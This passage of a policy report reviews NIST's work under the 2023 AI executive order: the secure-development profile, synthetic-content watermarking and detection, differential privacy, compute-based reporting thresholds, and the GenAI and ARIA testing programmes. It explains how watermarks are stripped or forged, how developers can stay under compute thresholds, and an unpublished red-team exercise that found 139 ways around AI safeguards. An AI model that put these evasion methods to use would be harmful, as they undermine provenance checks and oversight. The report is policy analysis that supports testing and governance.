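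Other commenters wanted NIST to go further. OpenPolicy (2024), a company that helps technology firms take part in policymaking, asked for more automation and continuous monitoring. It works with firms that sell AI security products, so it had a commercial interest in the request. Its letter also reproduces part of the draft, which shows some of NIST's revisions. Under PO.5.1, on protecting development environments, the draft had two AI-specific notes and the final text has seven. The additions include continuous monitoring of training activity and of environments that may contain unencrypted passwords or keys. OpenPolicy proposed no wording for that task, so other comments may have prompted the change.

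In *Comments of the Messaging Malware Mobile Anti-Abuse Working Group*, M3AAWG, an industry association that fights online abuse, argued that most organisations would buy AI systems or have others develop them, and so needed more detail on supply chains. It also asked NIST to organise the profile around an AI development life cycle and to give guidance on AI tools that write code. NIST kept the general software life cycle and invited organisations to adapt it. The profile does not distinguish between code written by people and code written by AI, because NIST assumed that organisations should check all code before using it. That assumption is sound in principle, but it does not help a company whose tools produce code faster than its staff can review it.

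### Operation and dangerous capabilities

The profile covers the sourcing of data, the training and evaluation of models, and their integration into other software. NIST excluded the deployment and operation of AI systems, as it had in the software framework. RV.1.1 still partly covers operation, because it recommends logging and analysing all of a model's inputs and outputs, most of which occur once customers are using the model. But an agency that wants instructions for running a model safely from day to day needs another document.

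Booth and colleagues also state that the profile addresses only cybersecurity risk. Its tasks can help a developer protect a model from theft or sabotage, but not decide whether the model is too dangerous to release. A developer could complete every task for a model that gave accurate instructions for making a biological weapon, if the model's data were clean and its weights secure. The title refers to dual-use foundation models, and the glossary repeats the 2023 order's definition of them, but the profile contains no separate or stricter tasks for such models.

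A participant in the forum discussion *NIST seeks comments on draft AI guidance documents* sharply criticised the draft for never mentioning that releasing a dual-use model could be dangerous, or that developers should evaluate the effects of such a model before anyone uses it. The complaint still applies to the final version. PS.1.3, for example, recommends monitoring the confidentiality of weights "for closed models only", which presupposes that the developer has already decided whether to publish them. NIST could reply that the order had called for a companion to a software security framework, and that deliberate misuse belonged in the misuse-risk guidelines.

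Security flaws are harder to separate from other harms in AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence. In March 2026, organisations responding to a NIST inquiry on agent security cited the profile among other risk frameworks, according to Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026). Anthropic and Microsoft told NIST that existing federal definitions of a security incident do not fit an agent that is authorised to act but causes harm.

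## Synthetic content and the smaller assignments, 2023 to 2024

The 2023 order defines synthetic content as images, video, audio and text generated or significantly altered by algorithms, including AI. NIST published its synthetic content report (NIST AI 100-4) on 20 November 2024, two months before the rescission. Three smaller assignments concerned differential privacy, international standards, and the screening of orders for synthetic DNA and RNA.

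### The four steps in section 4.5

The report was the first of four steps set out in the order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023). The last two were meant to help the public recognise genuine government photographs, videos and statements.

| Step | Responsible | Deadline | Position at the rescission |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Report on existing methods, 4.5(a) | Commerce Secretary | 26 June 2024 | Published 20 November 2024 |
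| Guidance on those methods, 4.5(b) | Commerce Secretary, with the budget office | 180 days after the report | No separate document |
| Instructions to agencies on labelling their own content, 4.5(c) | Budget office | 180 days after the guidance | Not yet due |
| Possible changes to purchasing rules, 4.5(d) | Federal Acquisition Regulatory Council | None | Dependent on the earlier steps |

Only the first step was clearly complete. The order required the Secretary to send the report to the budget office and the national security adviser, not to publish it, so officials may have had a version before November. If they received it on time, the guidance was due on 23 December 2024. If the deadline ran from publication, the guidance was due on 19 May 2025, four months after the rescission.

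NIST blurred the first two steps by calling the document its "first synthetic content guidance report". It may have hoped that one text would serve for both. But the introduction repeats the order's list of subjects for the report, and most of the text surveys techniques. A press officer deciding how to label an agency's photographs would learn what the options were, but not which to use. Agencies had another possible source of advice, because section 10.1(b)(viii)(C) required the budget office to recommend "reasonable steps to watermark or otherwise label output from generative AI" in its general guidance on government AI.

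NIST had released a public draft on 29 April 2024. Commenters included Adobe, the recording industry's trade associations and a group representing makers of medical imaging equipment (NIST).

### Watermarks

Anyone can see an overt watermark, such as a logo across a photograph. A covert watermark changes the pixels, sounds or words too slightly for people to notice, but software can detect it. NIST's *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024) concentrates on covert watermarks.

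Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. One method of watermarking text uses a formula to sort the possible next tokens into a "green" list and a "red" list, based on the preceding words, and the model chooses green tokens more often than it otherwise would. Anyone with the formula can repeat the sorting and count the green tokens. If the two lists are the same size, an ordinary text of 200 tokens would have about 100 green ones, usually within 14 either way, so a text with 140 almost certainly carries the watermark. But about one in 17 ordinary texts of 20 tokens would have at least 14 green ones, the same proportion, by chance.

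Watermarks are also easier to remove from short texts. For passages of about 225 words, repeated paraphrasing by another model can cut the detection rate to 20%. In practical tests, paraphrasing made little difference to detection in texts of more than about 400 words. A user can also disrupt the watermark by asking a model to put an emoji after every word and then deleting the emojis, so that the words before each token no longer match those the formula used. Some text cannot carry a watermark because the model has no choice of words, as in the answer to "1 + 1 =".

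Images have more room for a watermark, but researchers can remove these watermarks too, by adding random noise to the image and then using software to take the noise out. They have proved that this works on any watermark that keeps the image close, pixel by pixel, to an unmarked original. The proof does not cover some newer methods, which hide a pattern in the random noise from which an image generator starts. Researchers have also removed one of these newer watermarks, given enough access to the detector or a large collection of marked images.

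Watermarks can also be forged. For some text watermarks, attackers used their own model to write passages that detectors attributed to another developer's model 80% of the time. Developers could make forgery harder by keeping their detection methods private, but anyone checking a text or image would then have to use each developer's own service.

NIST also concedes that most watermarking software runs alongside the model rather than as part of it. Anyone with the code that runs an open model can usually switch the watermark off without retraining the model. Watermarks are therefore most useful for content from people who are not trying to hide its origin.

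### Signed metadata

Metadata is information attached to a file, such as its creation date and the device that made it. Anybody can edit ordinary metadata, so NIST discusses adding a digital signature. The signer's software uses a secret key to compute the signature from the content and its metadata. Anyone can then use a matching public key to check that the content and metadata are unchanged. A third party, called a certificate authority, vouches that the key belongs to the named signer. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, publishes the best-known specification for signed metadata in images, audio and video.

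Suppose a newspaper photographer takes a picture with a camera that signs its images. An editor crops it, and the editing software records the crop and signs the new version. A reader's browser could then show both steps. But many social media sites strip metadata to protect privacy, so if someone uploads the picture to one of them, the next viewer sees no history. NIST suggests adding a durable watermark as well, so that some information survives.

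The signature proves only that the signer made a claim about the picture. The camera may have altered the image with AI before signing it, or a thief may have extracted the signing key from the camera. Signed metadata can also expose people, for example by revealing where and when an activist took a photograph. At the time of the report, C2PA had tested its specification mainly through its own study of possible harms, and NIST called for more independent testing.

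Even accurate information may confuse the public. In one study NIST cites, participants trusted non-deceptive images less when the provenance record was incomplete than when they saw no record. Careless labelling could therefore do more harm than no labelling, if that result holds outside the study.

Four months after finishing the Generative AI Profile, NIST wrote that researchers had not fully examined how well many provenance techniques work, and that most might be years from widespread use on mobile devices. These admissions support the objection of SIIA, the software trade association, to the many provenance actions in the profile.

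### Detection without a mark

Detectors can also look for traces that a generator leaves by accident. In a video, these might be shadows that do not match the light or a face that blinks unnaturally. Other traces are statistical, such as the balance of fine and coarse detail in an image or how predictable each word of a text is. Developers usually train a classifier on real and synthetic examples, and it then scores each new item.

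The main limit is that detectors do worse on content from generators they were not trained on. For such images, accuracy was 61% to 70% in one 2023 study and 50% to 62% in a 2022 study. Guessing would score 50% on an evenly mixed set. Accuracy for video ranged from 62% to 99% in a 2023 survey, depending on the method and the test. Text detectors did little better than chance on short passages. On samples of about 750 words, they rated a synthetic text as more likely to be synthetic than a human one about 90% of the time, and the best detectors did so about 80% of the time after paraphrasing. Generators have improved since those studies, so the figures are a poor guide to performance in 2026.

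People do not reliably identify synthetic content. In one 2023 study, experienced chatbot users identified synthetic answers 61% to 100% of the time, but participants in another did no better than chance.

False accusations can make even a fairly accurate detector harmful. Suppose AI wrote 100 of 1,000 student essays, and a detector catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It flags 90 essays correctly and 45 wrongly, so a third of the accused students are innocent. NIST notes that universities have wrongly accused real students, and that detectors more often flag writing by non-native English speakers. Some researchers therefore set a very low rate of false alarms, such as 0.01%, and then report how much synthetic content the detector still catches. This is a better test when a mistake could ruin someone's career.

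### Child sexual abuse material and intimate images

NIST describes six measures against AI-generated abuse images:

| Measure | How it works | Limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Filtering training data | Developers remove abusive images before training | Filters miss some. A model can also combine innocent images of children with sexual images of adults |
| Filtering prompts | Software blocks requests that contain banned words or seem abusive | Users alter spellings or find substitutes, and can bypass filters in open-source software |
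| Filtering outputs | A classifier checks each image before the user receives it | It depends on well-labelled examples, and developers disclose little about what they block |
| Hashing | Platforms share digital fingerprints of confirmed images and look for matches | A small edit defeats an exact fingerprint. Looser ones can produce false matches or reveal the original image |
| Watermarks and metadata | A mark shows that AI made the image | Victims suffer with or without a mark, and abusers could put one on real images to deter investigators |
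| Red-teaming | Testers try to make the model produce such images | A successful test may create illegal material |

The makers of LAION-5B, a large public collection of images and captions, tried to filter it, but researchers still found real abuse material in it. The legal limit on testing is harder to solve with engineering. Producing or possessing child sexual abuse material is generally illegal in the United States, and companies had no immunity for red-teaming when NIST was writing. NIST suggests testing indirectly, by checking whether a model can make adult sexual content, whether it can make realistic images of children, and whether it combines other concepts well. A model that can do all three may be able to make abusive images, although researchers do not yet know how reliable that inference is.

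A classifier usually cannot determine from an intimate image of an adult whether the person consented, so platforms rely largely on reports from victims, through services such as StopNCII.org. NIST called for research into ways to relieve victims of the burden of reporting, but had none to recommend.

### Differential privacy and the privacy budget

NIST released its draft guidelines on differential privacy on 11 December 2023, six weeks after Biden signed the order. Near and Darais (2023), in *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, explain the guarantee by comparing two datasets that differ in one person's data. For any possible result S of an analysis M, the chance of getting that result must be similar with either dataset:

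Pr[M(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D₂) ∈ S]

In differential privacy, the number ε (epsilon) limits how much including one person's data can change the probability of any result. At ε = 0.1, the probability can change by a factor of at most about 1.1. At ε = 1 the limit is about 2.7, and at ε = 20 it is about 485 million, which by itself guarantees almost no privacy. A smaller ε requires more random noise, which makes the statistics less accurate.

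Each new analysis of the same data reveals a little more, and the values of ε add up. An agency that sets a total of 1, called its privacy budget, can publish ten analyses at 0.1 each before it must stop or accept weaker protection. Near and Darais report a consensus that 1 or less is usually strong protection, but many real systems use values up to 20. A buyer also needs to ask what the guarantee covers, since a vendor could protect each purchase in a shop's records without protecting a customer who made hundreds. The guarantee applies only to the published results and does not protect against theft of the original data.

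Near, Darais and colleagues (2025) published the final version, NIST SP 800-226, under the same title on 6 March 2025, more than four months after the order's deadline and six weeks after the rescission. According to NIST, the changes made the wording more precise, and the guidelines come with flow charts and sample code. The guidelines leave the choice of ε to the organisation.

### The plan for global standards

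NIST published the standards plan (NIST AI 100-5) on time, on 26 July 2024, after receiving 57 comments on an April draft. It concerns consensus standards, which companies, governments and other experts negotiate in bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The order had suggested four subjects: terminology, data handling, verifying that systems are trustworthy, and risk management. The plan recommends taking part in standards work, bringing in a wider range of participants and aligning standards across countries, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Guidance on NIST's Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards*. C2PA, for example, was seeking ISO approval for its metadata specification and would benefit if toolmakers in many countries adopted it. The plan set out actions for US agencies over the next 180 days but could not commit foreign governments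 or private standards bodies. Dunietz, Latonero and Roberts (2025) issued a new edition with minor editorial changes in April 2025.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA and RNA

On 16 February 2024, NIST announced a cooperative agreement with a nonprofit research consortium to develop safety tools for synthetic biology. Executive Order 14110 required NIST only to begin work with industry by April, so the agreement probably met that requirement well before any tools existed. The White House science office's framework was to explain how to identify dangerous sequences as knowledge of them changed. The Department of Homeland Security was to design stress tests of companies' screening and report the results every year. These tests were important because a company could follow a screening procedure and still miss an order for a dangerous sequence. In May 2025, Trump ordered the science office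 to revise or replace its framework, which left NIST's work without a settled policy to support.

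## Reporting on the most powerful models, 2024

Section 4.2 of the 2023 order required companies to report on their most powerful models, whereas following NIST's guidance was voluntary. The reports went to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls and surveys industries that matter to defence. The bureau surveyed developers in January 2024 and proposed a permanent reporting rule that September, but does not appear to have finalized it.

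### Who had to report, and under what law

Only companies developing potential dual-use foundation models, or intending to, had to report on training, model weights and red-team results. But the order's text in the Federal Register required any company, individual or organisation that acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its existence, location and total computing power. A cloud company with such a cluster would have had to report it even if it only rented the chips to others.

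Both duties rested on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the President obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", including for studies of whether American industry can support the national defence. An earlier executive order had delegated this power to the Commerce Department. The bureau already used it to survey companies about their employment, supply chains and finances.

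The bureau therefore had to present AI reporting as a matter of defence supply. It gave four reasons in the proposed rule, which the Federal Register (2024) published on 11 September:

- Makers of military equipment would need dual-use foundation models to stay competitive, so the government had to know who was building them.
- Unreliable models could cause fatal accidents in military use.
- Hostile actors could disable or manipulate poorly protected models.
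- Foreign adversaries or non-state groups could use the models to develop weapons.

The first three fit a law about industrial supply fairly well. The fourth fits less well because it concerns what an enemy might do with a model rather than whether defence companies can obtain one. The bureau answered that the government might need to invest in countermeasures. The Act also defines national defence to include homeland security, which helps the bureau's case.

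The Act also forbids officials from publishing companies' answers unless the President decides that secrecy would harm the national defence. Developers could report sensitive test results without showing them to competitors, but the public would not see them either.

### The thresholds

Nobody can test a model's capabilities before it exists, so the order used computing power to decide who had to report. It told the Secretary of Commerce to set thresholds and provided interim ones to apply until then. The Bureau of Industry and Security proposed some changes to the interim thresholds in September 2024.

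| Subject | Interim threshold in the order | Bureau's proposal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI models in general | More than 10^26 operations in training | The same |
| Models that learn mainly from biological sequences, such as DNA | More than 10^23 operations in training | The same, but in a separate survey |
| Computing clusters | 10^20 operations per second, in one data centre, with links of over 100 gigabits per second | More than 10^20 operations per second, with links of over 300 gigabits per second |

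An operation is one step of arithmetic, such as a multiplication or an addition. The usual estimate for a language model is:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations a computer performs per parameter for each token during training. It uses about two of these, a multiplication and an addition, to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to improve it. The bureau's proposal also counted a combined multiplication and addition as two operations.

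Training a model with 1 trillion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^12 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^25 operations, 10% below the threshold. Its developer would reach the threshold at about 16.7 trillion tokens, and could probably stop just short of that without making the model noticeably worse. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token. If this one used 100 billion, the same training would take 9 × 10^24 operations, less than a tenth of the threshold.

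A cluster at the reporting threshold, running at full theoretical speed, would perform 10^26 operations in 11.6 days. Real training is slower, and at 40% of that speed it would take 29 days. The cluster threshold therefore applied to owners who could train a reportable model in about a month. The bureau's version dropped the requirement that all the machines be in one data centre, so an owner could not avoid reporting by spreading a cluster over several buildings.

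The order does not explain why the biological threshold is a thousand times lower, but biological models tend to be much smaller than language models. A biological model with 5 billion parameters would reach 10^23 operations after training on about 3.3 trillion tokens. It would have too few parameters to meet the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model, but the interim threshold applied to "any model" that exceeded it, so it is unclear whether the developer would have had to report.

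### The survey and the proposed rule

On 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline, the bureau sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing dual-use foundation models or planning to. The September proposal would have replaced this single survey with quarterly notifications, and the bureau took comments on the proposal until 11 October.

Suppose a company decides in March to start a training run of 2 × 10^26 operations in August. Notifications cover the following six months, so the company must email the bureau by 15 April. The bureau then sends questions, which the company has 30 days to answer. It gets 14 days to complete any missing answers and seven to clarify unclear ones. If it then has nothing more to report, it must confirm this in each of the next seven quarters.

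The rule would have covered US citizens and permanent residents, organisations formed under US law (including their foreign branches), and anyone located in the United States. Universities and research centres would have counted as companies. A foreign developer with no American presence would not have had to report.

The bureau planned to ask companies about the three subjects in the order and for any other information on safety, reliability or risks to national security. It attributed all four categories to the order, which lists only three. It also dropped the order's link to NIST's red-teaming guidelines and asked only for results from "relevant" tests. The rule would therefore have worked without the guidelines, but companies would have had more say over which tests to report.

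Another change in wording could have exempted some large models from reporting. The order counted all the computing power used to train a model, while the proposal counted the operations in a "training run". Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations to teach a model to predict text and another 4 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers. Together the two stages exceed the threshold, but neither does alone. The proposal's definition of training covered both kinds of learning, but did not make clear whether developers had to add their operations together.

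The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them technology companies with ample resources. The low end was zero because the threshold for models was higher than "all or virtually all models in use". Reporting would take 5,000 hours a year in total, or about 330 hours per company if there were 15, a small burden for a company able to train such a model.

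When it announced the proposal, the Bureau of Industry and Security called the information "vital for ensuring these technologies meet stringent standards for safety and reliability", but the rule contained no such standards. It would have required developers to tell officials what they were building and which dangers they had found.

The bureau asked for comments on how often companies should report, how it should store their sensitive data and where it should set the thresholds. *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* (Omaar, 2024), written on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, objected to using computing thresholds.

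### What happened after January 2025

The rescission ended the President's instruction to collect reports, but it could not repeal the Defense Production Act. The bureau could still have finished the rule under that statute, but it would have had to redraft the proposal, which cited the 2023 order as part of its authority.

The Commerce Department's regulatory agenda for spring 2025 still listed the proposed reporting rule at the "Final Rule Stage", according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025). The same agenda included a plan to cancel another Biden-era measure, on exports of AI chips, but did not mark the reporting rule for cancellation. This is weak evidence that anyone meant to finish the rule, since entries can remain on an agenda because nobody has removed them.

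The bureau does not appear to have repeated the January 2024 survey or published any findings from it, so outsiders cannot judge whether the answers were useful. A new executive order in June 2026 again addressed the most capable models, but it used a classified threshold of cyber capability instead of computing power.

### The threshold and the models of 2026

In 2024 the bureau expected more companies to cross the thresholds as AI advanced. Figures from Anthropic allow a partial check. Most of the Claude models that the company released in 2026, including some that set new performance records, took less than 10^26 operations to train, according to Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). Kaplan was responding, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), to a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist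 that developers agree on limits based partly on how well their models predict text after the first stage of training.

The figures include reinforcement learning, according to a Twitter clarification that the forum thread *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) cites. Most of these models would therefore have been under the threshold even if the bureau had added the training stages together. By 2026, a training run that nobody had to report could produce a model that would have been at the world frontier in 2024.

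The rule might still have applied to Anthropic. Vladimir Nesov, a participant in the same thread, guessed that the company's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, took more than 10^26 operations to train. One such run would have required Anthropic to notify the bureau, which could then have asked about all its work on dual-use foundation models, including the smaller ones. The rule would not have covered a company that built capable models efficiently enough to stay under the threshold, unless that company owned a large enough cluster.

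Outsiders know little about how much computation was used to train these models. Nesov, for example, had earlier estimated that the initial training of some Claude Opus models took about 3 × 10^26 operations, but after Kaplan's post thought that several were probably below 10^26. A regulator that relied on such estimates would have pursued the wrong models.

The Secretary could have lowered the threshold. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, and the trillion-parameter model in the earlier example would use nine times that amount. A lower American threshold would have covered more of the 2026 models, along with some that were no longer unusual.

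### The dispute over compute as a trigger

A regulator can ask about compute before training starts, which gives it a large practical advantage over capability. The bureau's six-month notice period depended on this. Developers can estimate compute in advance, fairly authoritative methods exist for measuring it, and data centre operators may be able to check it, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). Capability tests need at least a partly trained model, and by then there may already be something dangerous to steal.

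Tests also miss dangers that nobody thought to look for. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) uses this argument to support compute as the main trigger. An expert panel would revise the compute thresholds, and capability tests would help calibrate them. The paper's aim is more ambitious than section 4.2's, because its proposal is meant to let governments pause training altogether.

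A compute threshold also exempts most of the industry from reporting. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that only a few companies could carry out frontier training runs in 2025, and that each did so once or twice a year. Kaplan's figures weaken this argument, since so few companies would have to report partly because the threshold misses capable models.

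Critics mostly argue that compute is a poor measure of danger. *The California Report* notes that models for different kinds of data need very different amounts of compute, and that training compute does not indicate how widely people will use a model. Its relation to capability also changes over time. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) objects to fixed thresholds because the training compute of frontier systems has doubled about every six months. That growth puts more models above the threshold, including ordinary ones, while better algorithms let capable models stay below it. A regulator would have to keep adjusting the threshold without being sure whether to raise or lower it.

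Developers can also deliberately stay below a threshold. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four techniques from earlier work by Pistillo and Villalobos: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, enlarging an already trained model, and giving a model more computing power when it answers questions. The last is the hardest to address under section 4.2, because the order counted only training operations. A model may solve problems in an hour of reasoning that it cannot solve in a minute, but its training total is the same either way.

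*Hardware-Level Governance* points out that neither the 2023 order nor the EU AI Act set up an independent technical way to check the compute figures that companies report. A developer could understate a run's compute or split the run between sites. The Defense Production Act lets the government inspect a company's records, but officials would first need a reason to suspect that something was missing.

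*The California Report* and *Beyond Training* both criticize compute thresholds but still accept compute as an easy first filter for finding developers who deserve a closer look. Section 4.2 used it in roughly this way, since crossing the threshold led to questions and not to a ban. The objections are therefore weaker against the bureau's rule than against a legal limit on training. A developer whose harmless model crossed the threshold lost some hundreds of hours to paperwork, while the government might never hear about a dangerous model that fell below it. The threshold of 10^26 was high, even though this difference is a good reason to set a reporting threshold low.

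Kaplan prefers to combine measures of what a finished model can do, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI contributes to building its successors. Independent evaluators would have access to the developers' internal processes. These measures relate more directly to the dangers, but they require far more intrusive access than quarterly reporting by email does.

Others would still count compute, but would include more than the compute that goes into one model. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* for restricting the computing power that companies use for research experiments. In the model Tadepalli uses, progress in AI software is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45, so doubling research compute alone would speed up progress by about 37%. The cluster reports under section 4.2 would have shown an owner's total computing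 power, but not how much of it went to experiments.

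## Red-teaming and testing: what was promised and what appeared, 2024

The 2023 order gave NIST until 26 July 2024 to establish guidelines for red-teaming AI models. NIST released test software and draft guidelines on a related subject that day. During the year it ran two evaluation programmes and tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, but it does not appear to have published a red-teaming procedure.

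### The assignment and NIST's answer

Section 4.1(a)(ii) of the order, as published in the Federal Register, required NIST to "establish appropriate guidelines", including "appropriate procedures and processes", so that developers could red-team their models before deployment. The work had to include testing environments and guidelines on the safety of dual-use foundation models, so NIST could not complete the assignment without both.

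Some outsiders expected more than the order called for. Carnegie Mellon University's *Supporting NIST's Development of Guidelines on Red-teaming for Generative AI* (2024) quotes a promise of "rigorous standards for extensive red-team testing", but section 4.1 of the order mentions only guidelines.

On 15 January 2025, five days before the rescission, the AI Safety Institute asked for comments on a second draft of its misuse-risk guidelines. The notice, Federal Register's *Request for Comments on AISI's Draft Document* (2025), calls this single document "responsive to" both section 4.1(a)(ii) and its subsection (A), on the safety of dual-use foundation models. The first draft, U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), quotes the same two provisions in a footnote.

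NIST's guidelines on deliberate misuse were at best a partial answer to the order's call for red-teaming guidance. The order expected red teams to look for misuse risks, but also for harmful or discriminatory outputs, unforeseen behaviour and other limitations. A hospital supplier that wanted to test whether its chatbot gave worse advice to some patients would need instructions that the guidelines do not provide.

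In November 2025, NIST's page tracking these assignments still described the agency as "developing guidelines for AI evaluation and red-teaming". The page listed the misuse-risk draft, the test software and the two evaluation programmes, but no red-teaming procedure. NIST published guidance on benchmarks in 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations*.

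Because the misuse-risk guidelines were still a public draft at the rescission, the order's weaker interim rule for company reports probably still applied.

Federal agencies disagreed about who does red-teaming. The order called for guidelines that developers could use themselves. *AI Red Teaming*, published by CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, defines red-teaming as third-party evaluation. CISA treats it as one part of the wider discipline of software testing and cites ARIA, a NIST evaluation programme, as an example of that discipline.

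### Dioptra and the testbeds

The test software, Dioptra, measures how much an attack degrades a model's performance. It covers three categories of attack, including data poisoning and evasion, in which an attacker alters the model's input. *NIST makes good on Biden's executive order on AI*, a summary by the law firm Faegre Drinker, called Dioptra the main one of five items that NIST and the institute released on 26 July.

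Suppose a carmaker's model recognises the road signs in 950 of 1,000 photographs. Its engineers use Dioptra to run an evasion attack that changes a few pixels in each photograph, and the model then recognises only 600. They add a defence and repeat the attack. Dioptra records the model, data and settings of each experiment, so another team can check whether the defence helped.

Dioptra predates the order. Its open-source development began in 2022, a spokesperson told SC Media (*NIST releases open source platform for AI safety testing*), and the July 2024 version added a web interface, user accounts and a record of each experiment. That record fits the order's definition of a testbed, which requires replicable testing. But Dioptra works best for tests with answers that can be scored as right or wrong, such as identifying a road sign. It is much less useful for testing whether a chatbot could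 help someone build a weapon.

NIST signed a memorandum with the Energy Department to support its work on testing environments. They announced it on 30 October 2024 in the Department of Energy's *DOE and Commerce Department Sign Memorandum of Understanding* (2024). The department's national laboratories would lend the AI Safety Institute staff and technical capacity. The partners planned classified evaluations of the chemical and biological risks of advanced models, and work on technologies that protect private data. They do not appear to have published any results, which is unsurprising for classified work but makes the partnership hard to assess. NIST's page also names the National Science Foundation as a partner but lists nothing it produced with NIST.

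### GenAI: text generators against detectors

NIST announced the GenAI programme on 29 April 2024. In its pilot, some teams submitted systems that summarised sets of news articles, and others submitted detectors that tried to tell those summaries from human-written ones. *2024 NIST GenAI (Pilot Study)*, by the organisers Iyer, Seo and colleagues (2025), scores each pairing partly by the chance that a detector would rate a random AI summary as more suspicious than a random human one. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

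Scores for individual pairings of detector and generator ranged from 0.5 or less to nearly 1. A few generators could fool most detectors, though a few detectors could identify text from almost every generator. Detectors improved over three rounds, but the number of outside teams fell from 11 to 6, so part of the improvement may have come from weaker teams dropping out. The pilot left out text that people write with AI help, which is probably harder to classify.

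The pilot is more relevant to the synthetic content report than to red-teaming. The order's initiative on evaluating AI capabilities was to focus on areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity, which are not closely related to the quality of news summaries. The programme survived the rescission, and NIST scheduled new challenges on text and image watermarks for October 2026.

### ARIA: three ways to test the same application

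ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI) was closer to the assignment. NIST launched it on 28 May 2024 to study how AI applications behave when people use them. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports that five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot. NIST tested applications with a fixed list of prompts (model testing), with people trying to make them fail (red-teaming), and with people using them normally (field testing).

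The scenarios were deliberately harmless, and each stood in for a more serious risk. NIST (2025) gives example scores for one application in each scenario, from 0 to 10, where a higher score means more risk:

| Scenario | What the red team tried to get | Risk it stood in for | Model testing | Red-teaming | Field testing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TV Spoilers | Plot twists and endings | Leaks of private, proprietary or dangerous information | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
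| Meal Planner | Recipes that broke the user's dietary rules | Harms from personalisation, such as bias | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |
| Pathfinder | False travel information | False statements made with confidence | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |

NIST warns against comparing the applications with each other because they had different tasks. Comparing the three tests of a single application is more useful. Each application's overall score is the highest of its three test results. The meal planner's score of 6.30 came from a script of only eight prompts, all about hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July. Its red-team result of 3.39, the average of trained annotators' judgements (3.74) and the red-teamers' own ratings (3.05), did not affect the overall score.

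Annotators also had trouble deciding when an application had failed. An application broke its rules if it released forbidden information or withheld permitted information. In the 741 initial judgements where annotators reached the question of whether a violation had occurred, they found one in 185, found none in 445, and could not tell in 111 (15%). A developer testing for dangerous knowledge would face the same difficulty with far more at stake.

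In GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, NIST division chief Mark Przybocki said that red-teaming and field testing could reveal unanticipated effects. ARIA does not certify products, and a good score is not official approval. On 18 September 2026, NIST published a manual for planning ARIA-style evaluations. It may be the closest thing to the procedures the order requested, but it covers the evaluation of AI applications generally and came out more than two years after the deadline.

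### The unpublished exercise of October 2024

NIST ran ARIA's red-teaming with Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that develops methods for evaluating AI. Any US resident aged 18 or over could join online, and 457 people enrolled. The organisers then drew on the 30 highest scorers for an in-person exercise at CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning and information security held in Arlington, Virginia, on 24–26 October 2024.

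*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) says the exercise was meant to find weaknesses in the systems and in their owners' security, and to judge whether the Generative AI Profile worked as a framework for such tests. Two teams attacked office software built on generative AI, looking for failures in six risk categories, and then assessed how useful the categories had been.

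Kennedy and colleagues call the government partner "undisclosed", although they thank colleagues at NIST. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, which relies on reporting by Wired in August 2025, identifies the exercise as part of ARIA and names the four targets:

- Llama, Meta's open-weight language model;
- Anote, a platform for building AI models;
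- Synthesia's generator of video avatars;
- a security system from Robust Intelligence, which is now part of Cisco.

Over two days, about 40 participants found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards, according to The Decoder. The failures included disclosing personal data and giving guidance for cyberattacks. The total is hard to interpret without the report, because it does not show how serious the problems were or how many occurred in each of the four very different products.

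Participants also reported that some of the profile's categories were too vague to be useful in practice, which is arguably the more important finding. If two testers understand "information integrity" differently, they will count different failures, and a company cannot compare their results. The profile had been final for three months by then, and the warning would have helped organisations deciding whether to test against it.

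NIST never published the report. A participant confirms this in a blog post, *unofficial publication* (2025), and hints at the reason by noting that it was January 2025. Several people familiar with the matter told Wired that officials withheld the report to avoid a clash with the incoming Trump administration. One participant suspected that the reason was hostility to work on diversity, equity and inclusion. Another theory was that the government had shifted its focus to weapons of mass destruction. A former NIST employee said that such studies had been "very difficult" to release even under Biden. NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment.

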